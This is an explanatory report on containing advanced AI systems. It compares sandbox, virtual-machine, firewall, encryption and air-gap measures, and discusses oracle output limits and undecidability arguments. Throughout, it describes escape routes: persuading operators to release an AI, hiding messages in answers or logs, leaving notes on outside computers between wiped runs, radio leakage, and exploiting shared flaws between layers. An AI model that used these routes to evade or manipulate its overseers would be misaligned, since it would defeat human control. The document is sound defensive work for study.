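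The other inputs are uncertain too. If the accident would cost $5bn, medium containment becomes worthwhile once its probability reaches 0.08%, and heavy containment at 1.7%. Caputo and colleagues say the severity of a loss of control is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. The table also assumes that medium containment removes three quarters of the risk from any system, but a more capable AI is more likely both to attempt an escape that matters and to defeat the cheaper barriers. The case for heavy containment therefore probably strengthens faster than the table implies as capability increases.

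The calculation is still useful if the team works backwards from the threshold. The project leader can ask whether anyone can defend an accident probability below 0.8%, without asking for an exact figure. That is easy for a program that sorts photographs, but for a model that finds new security flaws, the team would need evidence it probably doesn't have, so the sensible choice is at least medium containment.

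When the numbers are too uncertain even for this, Caputo and colleagues would use scenarios. Developers describe a harmful outcome and put its full occurrence in the highest class of risk and partial versions in lower classes. For containment, the full scenario might be a model that copies itself to outside computers and keeps running there. A model that reaches an outside computer during a test would be a partial version. If there is no useful scenario either, Caputo and colleagues would classify systems by their capabilities.

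### Grading the danger or the defence

Light, medium and heavy are grades of containment measures. Several better-known schemes instead grade the danger first and then assign safeguards to match. Confusing the two kinds of grading leads to bad choices.

Many tier systems for AI are modeled on biosafety levels. A laboratory must take one of four sets of precautions, depending on its assessment of how dangerous a microbe is and what it plans to do with it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels adapted the idea to AI, with stricter safeguards for models that have more dangerous abilities. OpenAI sets similar thresholds. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model in August 2026 after the model crossed the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

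Caputo and colleagues classify AI systems by expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. In their illustration, a fairly insignificant harm might be acceptable at an 85% chance but not at 95%, and a serious harm might be acceptable at 1% but not at 5%. They prefer this to classifying systems by ability alone because the harm also depends on who uses a system and how well others can defend themselves.

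Like Babcock and colleagues, Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND grade defences, but they define each security level by the attacker it should stop. The lowest level is meant to stop amateurs, and the highest is meant to stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states.

A project leader has to consider both the danger the system poses and the burden of each containment measure. It helps to start with the danger, because that determines what the container has to stop. The leader should then choose the least burdensome measure that would stop it. A leader who goes straight from "very dangerous system" to "heavy containment" may choose a measure that burdens the project without addressing the danger.

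Caputo and colleagues describe two ways of attaching safeguards to a class of risk. In the first, a company picks any combination that reduces the risk to an acceptable level, so it can weigh what each safeguard costs. In the second, a regulator prescribes the safeguards regardless of cost. Caputo and colleagues think the second approach may be better while the science is immature, or if the regulator doesn't trust companies to balance cost and risk properly. The light, medium and heavy labels are more helpful in the first approach, where the company has a choice.

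A scheme based on danger can also rule out all three tiers. Caputo and colleagues say developers should not deploy a system if no available safeguard reduces the risk enough. The equivalent for containment is that a laboratory with no adequate container should not run the system, even as a test.

A correctly classified system can still lack the safeguards it was assigned. In May 2025 Anthropic first released models with filters that block help with making biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run on contractors' conversations for the next eleven months. Somebody had to check the conversations to find the gap, because a correct classification would not have revealed it.

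### When a system is safe because it is weak

Anthropic's August 2026 report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) as low, up from very low in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its models as of July, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

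They were much less satisfied with the argument than with the rating. They thought the report was far from enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they assessed the company's account of its safeguards without testing the safeguards themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during publication.

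If a system is safe mainly because its abilities are limited, a container that is adequate for it may be inadequate for the next model. The laboratory then has to judge each model's abilities accurately, which has been getting harder. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's previous report, from February. By then, Anthropic's models had done so well on the company's tests of research ability that the tests were no longer informative, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff members. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low.

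METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) also drew on the fact that Claude Opus 4.6 had already been public for weeks without a major incident. The reviewers would have been less confident without this evidence. It is reasonable evidence about a released model, but a laboratory choosing a container for a new model cannot have it, because the choice comes before the release.

Outsiders will often be unable to check a laboratory's judgment of how capable its AI system is. METR had far more access for its November assessment than for the October review, and it published its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.

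A laboratory should choose a container suited to the model it expects to have next, and start building the container before it has that model, because a secure system needs time, repeated revision and careful review by many independent experts (Babcock and colleagues, 2017). A team that waits for proof that light containment is no longer enough will have to build medium containment in a hurry, with the more capable model already running.

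## Building light and medium containment

Babcock and colleagues thought it was too early to write another sandbox from scratch. They advised developers to adapt existing security tools and study how well those tools would hold up against an AI. Building containment is therefore mostly a matter of choosing and configuring tools, and it helps to know the drawbacks of each.

An agent spends much of its time waiting for its model to answer, and a sandbox around the agent's tools doesn't lengthen that wait. *ParaCell* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that running tools takes about 40% of an agent's time. At that share, if a sandbox makes the tools take 50% longer, the whole task takes only 20% longer.

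The 2016 and 2017 papers don't give a number for the border between light and medium containment. A reasonable border is a 10% increase in the time a whole task takes, because smaller differences are hard to notice. In the tests for *Airlock* (2026), a paper on isolating rogue agents, ordinary variation made the same model take 5% less time per step in one set-up than in another.

### Languages, sandboxes and firewalls

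The easiest barrier to add is the programming language. Memory-safe languages such as Rust and Haskell prevent the common mistakes that let an attacker corrupt a program's memory, so a program with no network functions shouldn't be able to open a connection. However, *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that safe programs usually call libraries written in unsafe languages, that machine-learning libraries use a lot of C++ for speed, and that some computations can even cause hardware glitches that corrupt memory. Developers who already use a memory-safe language have no extra work to do, but switching to one means rewriting code. The language also restricts only the programs written in it, so it helps little if an agent can write and run programs in any language.

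An operating-system sandbox restricts any program, because the kernel (the core of the operating system) refuses every request that the developer hasn't allowed. In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) built one for agents on Linux. It added about 5 milliseconds to the start of each command, and a database ran as fast inside it as outside, within measurement noise. Python and several common build tools ran unmodified once the sandbox allowed access to their temporary folders.

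*ActPlane* (2026) describes a similar system that enforces rules on what agents do. With 32 rules loaded and none triggered, a replay of 68 agent actions took 1.9% longer. Compiling the Linux kernel, a much harsher test, took 6.5% longer.

Operating-system sandboxes leave the kernel exposed. Wang and Zheng say their tool does not protect against kernel flaws, and they recommend a small virtual machine when mutually hostile users share a computer.

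A firewall controls what data may leave the sandbox and where it may go (egress control). Most firewall rules list permitted addresses. Wang and Zheng consider such rules necessary but insufficient, because the same address can serve both a legitimate service and an attacker. A firewall can apply finer rules by inspecting each web request, but for encrypted traffic this works only if the programs inside the sandbox trust a special certificate that lets the sandbox read the traffic.

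In Wang and Zheng's test, rules about particular destinations raised the round-trip time for a short message from 20 to 55 microseconds. The added 35 microseconds is negligible compared with a call to a model, which takes at least a tenth of a second.

Developers notice a firewall when it blocks something they or their agents need. In the *SideKernel* survey, eight of the 33 current and former sandbox users had trouble getting network connections to work, one of the two most common complaints. Agents may also need packages that nobody planned for. In 30.8% of the 6,833 agent sessions studied in *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent used new software packages after its first step. A firewall that blocks downloads will stop some of those sessions partway through, unless the team has already installed the packages or keeps an internal copy.

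### Containers and virtual machines

Many teams run agents in software containers, using tools such as Docker. A software container packages a program with its files and gives it its own view of the computer, but all the containers on a machine share one kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a security framework for agents on computing clusters, warns that a single kernel flaw is therefore enough to let an agent escape. Software containers are popular because they need few computing resources. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), 512 containers running at once used 5% of a large server's memory.

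gVisor, an open-source project from Google, puts a second kernel between the program and the real one. This second kernel is itself an ordinary program. It handles the program's requests, so far fewer of them reach the real kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a system for healthcare, reports that gVisor added 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and 20% to 40% to sequential file reads. The model's replies took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice.

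gVisor can be much slower than Docker at compiling large programs. *Goldilocks Isolation* (2025) compares gVisor with a rival product, Edera, which compiled the Linux kernel 5% slower than Docker and "59% faster than gVisor". Depending on what "faster" means, gVisor took between 1.7 and 2.6 times as long as Docker. The paper focuses on Edera, so the comparison may be biased in Edera's favor.

gVisor has to imitate Linux, and any imperfection can break a program. Tan, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent*, checked how often this happens. Their company runs millions of gVisor sandboxes a day for RL. They ran 74,379 test cases both with and without gVisor. At first 85.18% passed under gVisor, compared with 86.78% without it. After fixes the gVisor figure was 86.91%.

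Although the totals were nearly tied, two of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2 still failed under gVisor, while all of them passed without it. To get this far, Tan and colleagues used AI agents to analyse thousands of cases and contributed more than ten fixes to gVisor, which other users now get too. One fault had made a common terminal program use 96.6% of a processor core when it should have used almost none. They advise rerunning any failed case without gVisor before blaming the sandbox, since about 13% of the cases failed without it too.

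A virtual machine gives the agent its own kernel, so an agent that exploits a flaw in that kernel would also have to break the software that runs the virtual machine to reach the host computer. Firecracker, which Amazon uses in its cloud, is a stripped-down virtual machine called a microVM. According to *Tide* (2026), the big hosted agent platforms now run each agent in its own microVM.

Firecracker is usually said to start in about 125 milliseconds and use 3 MB of extra memory, figures that *The Computer System Trail* (2026) repeats. They date from 2020, when Amazon's engineers described Firecracker, but they still look about right. Wang and Zheng list start-up times of about 100 milliseconds for Firecracker, 200 for gVisor and 300 for Docker, although they describe tests only of Docker and their own tool.

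Isolation is rarely the main reason a sandbox starts slowly. Sivaraman and colleagues found that a new software container that needed three large Python packages took 17.4 seconds to be ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. When they restored a saved copy of the sandbox's memory with a package already loaded, it was ready in under half a second. A team whose sandbox starts slowly may only need to store its packages better.

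Once running, a virtual machine can slow down memory-heavy programs. Wu and colleagues measured slowdowns of up to 50% on programs that access scattered locations in a large memory. The slowdown grows when a team rents a virtual machine from a cloud company and runs its own virtual machines inside it. There, agent tasks took about a third longer in conventional virtual machines than in the design Wu and colleagues propose. Allocating memory in larger blocks removed nearly all of the difference, but used 23% more memory on average in their traces of agents at work. gVisor runs inside rented virtual machines without special support, which is one reason Tencent chose it.

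### Confidential computing, emulation and special hardware

Confidential computing uses processor features to keep a virtual machine's memory unreadable even to the computer that hosts it. By itself this protects a program from its host, which is nearly the opposite of containment. *Airlock* uses it for containment by putting the agent in one confidential virtual machine and the supervisor that checks the agent's file and network requests in another. An agent that takes over its own machine still can't change the rules or the records. Even an attacker who later takes over the supervisor can't rewrite records more than a few seconds old, because the supervisor has already sent them to an outside log that accepts only additions. This largely provides the trustworthy logs that a container is supposed to guarantee.

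On 12 agent tasks, the work on the local computer took 33% longer than with the agent and supervisor in one machine. Whole tasks took 7% longer, or 11% with the tamper-proof log switched on. The tests ran on a cheap development board that imitated the processor features in software, because nobody yet sold a processor that had them, so the real hardware should be faster. *AgenTEE* (2026), another early prototype, kept the overhead below 5.15%, but with two very small language models.

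Instruction-level emulation carries out each of the program's instructions in software. Analysts of malicious software use it because they can inspect every step. The program doesn't run directly on the real processor, but the emulator can have flaws too. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the overhead of emulation for AI agents.

If emulation made an agent's tools ten times slower and tools took 40% of its time, whole tasks would take 4.6 times as long. That is within the same order of magnitude, so emulation could just about serve as medium containment for an agent's tools. Emulating the whole training of a model would make all of it ten times slower.

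Specialized hardware is the vaguest item on the 2017 list. One current candidate is the data processing unit, a network card with its own processor. *Airlock* suggests moving the supervisor onto such a card, which Nvidia also promotes. An agent that took control of the computer would then still face checks on a separate device. Those checks cover only what passes through the card, and the card's software could have flaws. The team also has to buy the cards and design its system around them.

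With the border at 10%, the mechanisms fall into these tiers:

| Mechanism | Measured cost | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Safe language | None measured | Light for new code, medium if the team must rewrite a large program |
| Operating-system sandbox | 1.9% on agent actions, 6.5% on compiling | Light |
| Firewall | 35 microseconds per message | Light if agents can still get the packages they need |
| gVisor | 2–5 milliseconds per connection, 20–40% on file reads | Light, but medium for agents that compile a lot |
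| MicroVM | 100–125 milliseconds at start, up to 50% on memory-heavy programs | Light, but medium for memory-heavy or nested use |
| Confidential virtual machines | 7–11% on whole tasks (prototype) | On the border |
| Instruction-level emulation | No figure for agents | Medium for tools at best |
| Specialized hardware | None measured | Medium, because of buying and redesign |

### Resetting and drills

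One of the two procedural measures in medium containment is to stop the AI from accumulating information about its researchers between runs, since that information could help it manipulate them.

Wiping the sandbox is now very fast. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review, describes a system that returns a sandbox to an earlier state in under ten milliseconds. But a wipe affects only what is inside the sandbox. Wang and Zheng's method can undo an agent's changes to files but not its messages over the network, so an agent could leave notes on an outside computer and read them in its next run. A wipe also can't remove what the model has learned in training. If developers train it on records of earlier runs, they first need to remove the details about researchers from those records.

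Developers tend to want their setup kept between sessions, not wiped. Having to set everything up again from scratch was one of the two most common complaints in the *SideKernel* survey, so SideKernel has a command, typed inside the sandbox, that saves changes for later sessions. An AI under test could use a command like that to pass information from one run to the next. A better compromise is a standard image that people prepare with all the tools installed and that the AI can't alter.

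The other procedure is real-time outside supervision, with enough redundancy that one missed alarm isn't disastrous. Staffing this is expensive. One post staffed around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or just over four full-time employees, and two independent posts take more than eight, which would nearly double the payroll of a team of ten. Automated monitoring like OpenAI's is much cheaper for a small team, but someone still has to respond to the alarms.

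Drills show whether anyone responds to an alarm. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock and colleagues worry that developers will ignore or disable an alarm that seems to go off for nothing, and they want the drills varied. They also suggest putting a security researcher in the AI's position to see how far the researcher gets. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, now uses AI for similar work. In March 2026 it introduced a benchmark that measures whether agents can break out of software containers, and in July it described an exercise in which advanced models searched its own research platform for configuration mistakes.

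Such exercises test the barriers. To test the staff, someone has to set off a realistic alarm without warning and time how long the run takes to stop. A two-hour monthly drill takes up little more than 1% of each participant's working time.

### Graphics processors and clusters

Babcock and colleagues found two difficulties that are specific to AI work. The first is that AI software relies on graphics processors (GPUs), and a program generally needs much greater privileges to use a GPU than to use the main processor. The drivers that control GPUs are complicated and need low-level access to the hardware, so an attacker has many possible ways to exploit them. Babcock and colleagues weren't sure how to solve this, but they suggested checking and limiting the commands that a program can send to the GPU, or modifying open-source drivers.

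Agent developers have mostly avoided the problem by keeping the model out of the sandbox. *Tide* describes a microVM that holds the agent's files, its tools and the program that carries out its actions, while the model runs elsewhere as a service. The code the agent writes never needs the GPUs that run the model.

This doesn't help when the agent's task is machine learning, because the agent then needs a GPU inside the sandbox. gVisor gained GPU support in 2024 or 2025, according to the personal blog tianpan.co (2026), and Tan and colleagues consider it more GPU-friendly than microVMs. Neither source gives a measured overhead for GPU work.

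Confidential computing helps with only part of the problem. *Airlock* notes that newer platforms let a virtual machine verify a device before using it and protect the connection to that device from the host. Its example is a network card, but the same protection on a GPU would keep a compromised host from reading data sent to it. An AI with permission to use the GPU could still attack the GPU's firmware.

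The second difficulty is fitting sandboxes to training runs that use many machines. Babcock and colleagues imagined a cluster in which the machines connect to each other but not to the internet, and each one runs a trusted enforcer alongside the untrusted AI.

Running many separate sandboxes on a cluster is now routine. Kubernetes, the most widely used software for managing clusters, lets operators run a job under gVisor or in a lightweight virtual machine, and *Containing the Autonomous Operator* describes a Kubernetes project for isolating code that models write. RL on programming tasks needs huge numbers of these sandboxes, so developers are tempted to make them lighter. *SWE-MiniSandbox* (2026) doesn't use software containers and cuts preparation time to a quarter. It relies partly on chroot, an old Linux feature for restricting which files a program can see, which Wang and Zheng give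 as an example of a control with weak guarantees.

These sandboxes exchange little data with each other, whereas the machines in a training run exchange data constantly. Checking all of that traffic would be slow. The channel between the two virtual machines in *Airlock* carried 51% to 70% less data per second than an ordinary connection. An extra 35 microseconds per message, as in Sandlock, is harmless for an agent that calls its model every few seconds, but it would add 0.35 seconds to each second of work for a program that sends 10,000 messages a second, one after another. For training, the realistic option is probably a strict barrier around the whole cluster that lets the machines inside communicate freely.

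### How layers add up

None of these mechanisms is enough by itself, so Babcock and colleagues nest them. The AI can attack an outer layer only after it has broken the inner ones. A light system might have an operating-system sandbox and a firewall. A medium system would add a microVM and outside supervision, and a heavy system would add more layers, such as an air gap or encrypted computation. A team that keeps its layers separate can therefore start with a light system and strengthen it later without rebuilding it.

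A second layer of containment helps less if it fails for the same reasons as the first. Suppose each of two layers fails against 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 1% of attacks get through both. If the layers share a flaw, so that every attack that breaks one also breaks the other, 10% get through and the second layer adds nothing. If a shared flaw accounts for half of each layer's failures and the rest are independent, about 5.3% get through, which is roughly five times the rate for fully independent layers and half the rate for a single layer.

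An operating-system sandbox inside a Docker container is a weak combination because both depend on the same kernel. Running the sandbox inside a microVM is better because the microVM's barrier doesn't rely on the kernel inside it. This is why Babcock and colleagues recommend combining tools from different categories.

Even if each attempt has only a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 63%. Layers therefore need tripwires that go off as soon as the AI breaks the first layer, before it can build on its progress. Babcock and colleagues suggest putting the tripwires in the outer layers, where the AI would find them harder to study, and adding fake escape routes as traps.

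Some attacks bypass most of the layers. For example, an AI that persuades an operator to help it doesn't need to break the virtual machine. *The AGI Containment Problem* treats such routes as more critical to defend, because they leave the AI with few layers to get through.

### A ready-made toolkit

Teams no longer have to assemble all of this themselves. In August 2025 the UK institute released a set of sandboxes for Inspect, its free framework for testing what AI models can do. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, from AISI, describes three plug-ins. The Docker plug-in is an easy way to start. The Kubernetes plug-in handles more complex environments and adds or removes software containers as needed. The third plug-in uses Proxmox, a system for running virtual machines, and is meant for high-risk tests.

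The toolkit's guide grades isolation on three separate axes. Tooling covers which tools the model can use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps the model from escaping to the underlying computer, and network isolation limits what it can reach over the network. A test of whether a model can break out of its sandbox might allow every tool, with the strongest host isolation and no network access. A test of ordinary programming might need some internet access but only moderate host isolation. A single label such as "medium" would hide these differences. The institute leaves the decision for each test to the senior person responsible and the technical lead.

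Inspect and the model both run outside the sandbox, and Inspect sends the model's commands into it. Everything that happens inside therefore starts with a command from Inspect, which makes it easier to control. The weak point is the output that Inspect receives from the sandbox. AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day try to attack Inspect's code, and says it is working on defences.

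The institute has helped the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, METR and Apollo Research to adopt the sandboxes. According to AISI, Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, gave up its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months. Secure sandboxes were among the "features which would take us months to build ourselves" that Apollo cited, so its developers adopted them partly to save work.

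## What heavy containment gives and what it takes away

Inspect's sandboxes let developers do most of their normal work. Heavy containment gives up much of that work for barriers meant to hold against a superintelligent system. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) repeats the philosopher David Chalmers's point that an AI confined to a virtual world, with no information about the real one, cannot help with any real problem. Even heavy containment must therefore let some information through if the AI is to be useful, and the difficulty is deciding how much.

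### A few yes/no answers

An AI that can talk to people may be able to escape without breaking any software. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) mentions informal experiments in which one person played a boxed AI and tried to talk another into releasing it. The "AI" succeeded surprisingly often. Babcock and colleagues would prevent this with a scheme from *Leakproofing the singularity*, which limits the AI's output to a small number of yes/no answers and has a program securely shuffle them before anyone sees them.

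In that paper Yampolskiy proposes asking only "safe questions", which people could eventually answer without the AI. Suppose a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, one of which works, and each takes three years to develop and test. If the scientist picks at random, finding the cure takes three or six years, with an average of four and a half. An honest AI cuts this to three years, while a hostile one can make it six, the same as an unlucky random pick. The answer is a single bit, which leaves little room for a hidden message, and a group of experts would check that each question was safe.

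Ten yes/no answers carry ten bits of data, enough for 1,024 different messages but only slightly more than one letter stored at eight bits. A page of 3,000 characters takes up 24,000 bits, so an AI limited to ten answers a day would need about six and a half years to send one.

Babcock and colleagues don't explain how the shuffling would work. The program might report ten yes-or-no answers in random order, without their questions. The reader would then learn only how many answers were "yes", such as how many of ten designs will fail, but not which ones. This leaves 11 possible messages instead of 1,024. If the program keeps each answer next to its question, all 1,024 messages remain possible, and the shuffling only disrupts those that depend on the order of the answers.

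The scheme works best for choosing from a list people have already made. If one of 1,024 candidate drugs works, ten honest yes-or-no answers are enough to identify it, and one trial will confirm it. Testing the drugs one by one would take about 512 trials on average. But the AI can't design a new drug, write a program or explain its reasoning. It could still help a little in mathematics. A computer inside the container could check the AI's proof and release one bit to report that it is valid, so mathematicians would learn that the theorem is true but not why.

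Heavy containment makes debugging much harder, because developers need error messages, records of what the AI did and some view of its internal activity, and an AI might hide a message in any of these. In principle, ten yes/no answers could find one faulty line among 1,024 by halving the search each time, but if the answers come from the AI, it can point to the wrong line. *The AGI Containment Problem* acknowledges that restricting an AI to multiple-choice answers "severely" reduces both its usefulness and what researchers can learn from it, which is a serious drawback in a container meant for studying the AI.

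Armstrong and O'Rourke's version of the scheme is less strict. Developers estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow only shorter ones, or they write a list of permitted answers. The AI might choose the company on a list whose shares will do best next week, and receive a reward based on how those shares perform. It could also choose a research project. The developers would fund that project and another picked at random, then reward the AI according to how much better its choice did. The method is unsuitable for questions where giving an answer can make it true. For example, investors who hear the AI's tip may push up the price of the shares.

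Several safe answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose developers trust messages of up to five bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers and so needs ten. They might ask one AI for the first half of the answer and another for the second, but the two AIs could then cooperate on a ten-bit message that nobody has judged safe. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow splitting a question this way only if the developers can check the first half, reward the first AI and shut it down before they start the second. They also want each AI to care only about the reward for its next answer, because an AI with longer plans could spread a harmful message over many answers. A daily limit isn't enough, because a laboratory that asks ten yes-or-no questions a day receives 3,650 bits a year.

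A hostile AI might also refuse to help. Christiano raises this problem in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a follow-up to his 2010 essay. He imagines a genie that hates its owner and can speak only through a filter, which the owner can set to change the genie's messages in any way. The owner seems unable to gain anything, because the genie can tell when it is being tricked into helping.

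Armstrong and O'Rourke get round this in their other design, the "counterfactual Oracle", which allows long answers on the assumption that the AI acts to earn its reward. Usually the AI shuts down without any reward before anyone reads its answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the prediction automatically. Only hidden answers can earn a reward, so the AI gains nothing by manipulating its readers.

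In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. Publishing a prediction changed the result, so a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the network predicted 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer. The design also requires a question with a measurable outcome and a judge that the AI can't influence. If training has given the AI some other goal, the reward may not restrain it, so the design falls short of the 2017 standard for heavy containment.

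### Computing on data nobody can read

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Suppose someone wants an untrusted computer to add 3 and 5. She adds a secret number to each, 40 to the first and 17 to the second, and sends 43 and 22. The computer returns 65. She subtracts 57, the sum of her secret numbers, and gets 8. The computer has done the addition without access to the original numbers or their sum. Practical schemes are far more complicated and can also multiply, so they can run a whole neural network on encrypted data.

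Companies usually want this technique to protect customers' data from the computer that processes it, but in containment it protects the outside world from the AI. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) explains that an encrypted AI's predictions and actions also come out encrypted, and a person with the secret key chooses what to decrypt. If the AI tried to send a command to another computer, that computer would receive meaningless numbers. An encrypted computation also goes through the same operations whatever the data, so encryption should make it harder for the AI to signal through the computer's power use, a route that worries Babcock and colleagues.

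Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* uses encryption to get a safe AI out of an unsafe one:

1. Researchers write a checker that can verify that certain programs are "friendly", meaning safe for humanity.
2. They encrypt a self-improving, unfriendly AI and run it together with the checker.
3. The AI modifies itself until the checker accepts the result.
4. The researchers dismantle the original AI and decrypt only the program that passed.

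The checker only has to recognize friendly programs written in a special form that makes them easy to verify. It still requires a precise definition of friendliness, and Christiano admits that it is optimistic to assume researchers have one. The person with the key is another weakness, since curiosity or pressure might lead them to decrypt unapproved output. If cryptographers can make a key that decrypts only approved output, the researchers could keep that one and destroy the full key.

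The idea of a cryptographic box still attracts interest. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* describes a plan its author had after four months of learning the necessary mathematics and programming, starting in September 2023.

Encrypted computation is slow, and the slowdown depends on the encryption scheme, the model and the hardware. If everything ran 1,000 times slower, a reply that normally takes ten seconds would take almost three hours, which might be acceptable for an important question, but a 90-day training run would take about 246 years. Even if everything ran only 100 times slower, the training run would take about 25 years. A team might therefore encrypt a finished model and ask it a few questions, but it would have to train the model behind weaker barriers, and the model would acquire its dangerous abilities there.

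Encryption also hides the AI from its developers. They can't read its logs or watch its internal activity without decrypting them, and whatever they decrypt may contain a message meant to manipulate them. They could run the monitors inside the encryption and decrypt only one alarm bit, but the monitors would then be slow too. Encryption also doesn't make an answer any less persuasive once it is decrypted, so it is best combined with a limit on output length.

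### Air gaps and remote sites

An air gap stops an AI from copying itself over the internet, breaking into distant computers or downloading tools. It also keeps outside hackers from reaching the AI. In Babcock and colleagues' example of heavy containment, the air-gapped data centre is in a very inaccessible place, which would also make spying and theft harder.

Besides leaving the tests, monitors and hardware behind it unprotected, an air gap may not stop all communication. *The AGI Containment Problem* points out that computers emit radio signals, and Babcock and colleagues mention speculation that an AI could turn ordinary components into a radio. How much this matters depends on what the AI wants to send. Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, suggests making the AI's program too large to leak unnoticed, and puts GPT-3 at about 175 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a flash drive.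 A hidden radio link that carried 100 bits a second would take about 444 years to send a program of that size, but only four minutes to send an accomplice a page of text.

People are probably a bigger weakness than radio. An air-gapped team has to bring in every software package by hand and train on stored copies of web pages, and it can't rent computers in the cloud. *The AGI Containment Problem* warns that developers may make unintended connections to get round technical problems. For instance, a developer whose program fails because a package is missing might plug in a phone to download it.

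Lampson saw a similar danger in 1973. One of his rules, which Yampolskiy lists, is that if a confined program calls an untrusted program, the untrusted program must be confined too. By the same reasoning, a laptop that carries files to and from an air-gapped computer belongs inside the barrier.

Babcock and colleagues add that an action that releases an AI, such as plugging in a cable, can look harmless, especially to someone who doesn't know why it matters. Only a few people need to deal with the AI directly, so a laboratory can screen and train them carefully. But they would face the AI's cleverest tricks, and one of them might release it for ideological reasons.

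### The argument that containment is impossible

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that no arrangement of this kind can guarantee safety. They build on the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it would harm people. If one could, it could be given a program that may or may not stop, with a harmful instruction added at the end. The combined program would harm people only if the original program stopped, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Alfonseca and colleagues then assume that a superintelligence could run any program as part of its work, so checking it would be as hard as checking every program.

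The theorem counts a superintelligence as contained if the control strategy blocks it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A box that blocks every action not known to be harmless may be perfectly safe, but it doesn't meet this definition because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem therefore rules out a container that is both completely safe and no stricter than necessary, and heavy containment gives up the second property.

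Alfonseca and colleagues concede that an approximate checker could have an error rate as small as one likes, though never zero. They point out that people run billions of programs every day without a formal guarantee of safety, but doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge objected that developers need to check particular programs, not all possible ones. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, which anyone can see is safe. Similarly, no procedure can settle every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem.

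CSER also suggests building an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. That is reasonable for an oracle that answers questions, but a coding agent's job is to write and run programs that nobody has seen before. A laboratory that took this advice would have to give up coding agents, one of the main uses of current AI. CSER also admits that even a particular AI system may be too complex to predict in practice.

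A more recent paper, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, again uses Turing's result, together with Kurt Gödel's theorems about the limits of formal proof, to argue that any sufficiently powerful AI will behave unpredictably. Even if this is true, containment can still use barriers that don't rely on predicting what the AI will do.

A laboratory can also check what the AI produces and reject any output that fails. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system. The AI has to stop after a fixed number of steps, and a judge program then examines its output. If the judge rejects the output, the system returns a standard answer that the judge accepts. Every output the system returns therefore satisfies the judge, even if nobody could have predicted what the AI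 would produce.

The judge needs computing time, and some of the answers it rejects may have been useful. But the main difficulty, as Melo and colleagues acknowledge, is writing the judge. To approve a superintelligence's design for a new drug, it has to recognize dangers that human experts might miss. A judge that accepts only "yes" or "no" is much easier to write, but it would reject the drug design.

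The guarantee is also weaker for agents. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) warn in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that it may fail when developers run a model in a loop, because the judge examines one output at a time and the loop may never end. They suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop. This prevents an endless loop, but a hundred commands that each look harmless can still do harm together, like the two five-bit answers.

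### Many barriers against a human-level AI

Turchin combines more than 50 measures in four levels rather than looking for one perfect barrier. His model is based on the safety systems of nuclear power plants. The innermost level is a design that fails safely. The second limits the AI's abilities and shuts it down if it turns against its developers. The third is a set of barriers to escape, and the fourth is a set of ways to stop an AI that has already escaped.

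If each of four independent levels fails 10% of the time, all four fail together only once in 10,000 times. Turchin mentions the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection to this kind of calculation, which is that a sufficiently powerful agent may get through or around every level. If a stronger AI could defeat each level 90% of the time, it would defeat all four 66% of the time. Turchin therefore thinks that many measures together might well hold a human-level AI but perhaps not a superintelligent one. His system is meant to keep a human-level AI from becoming superintelligent.

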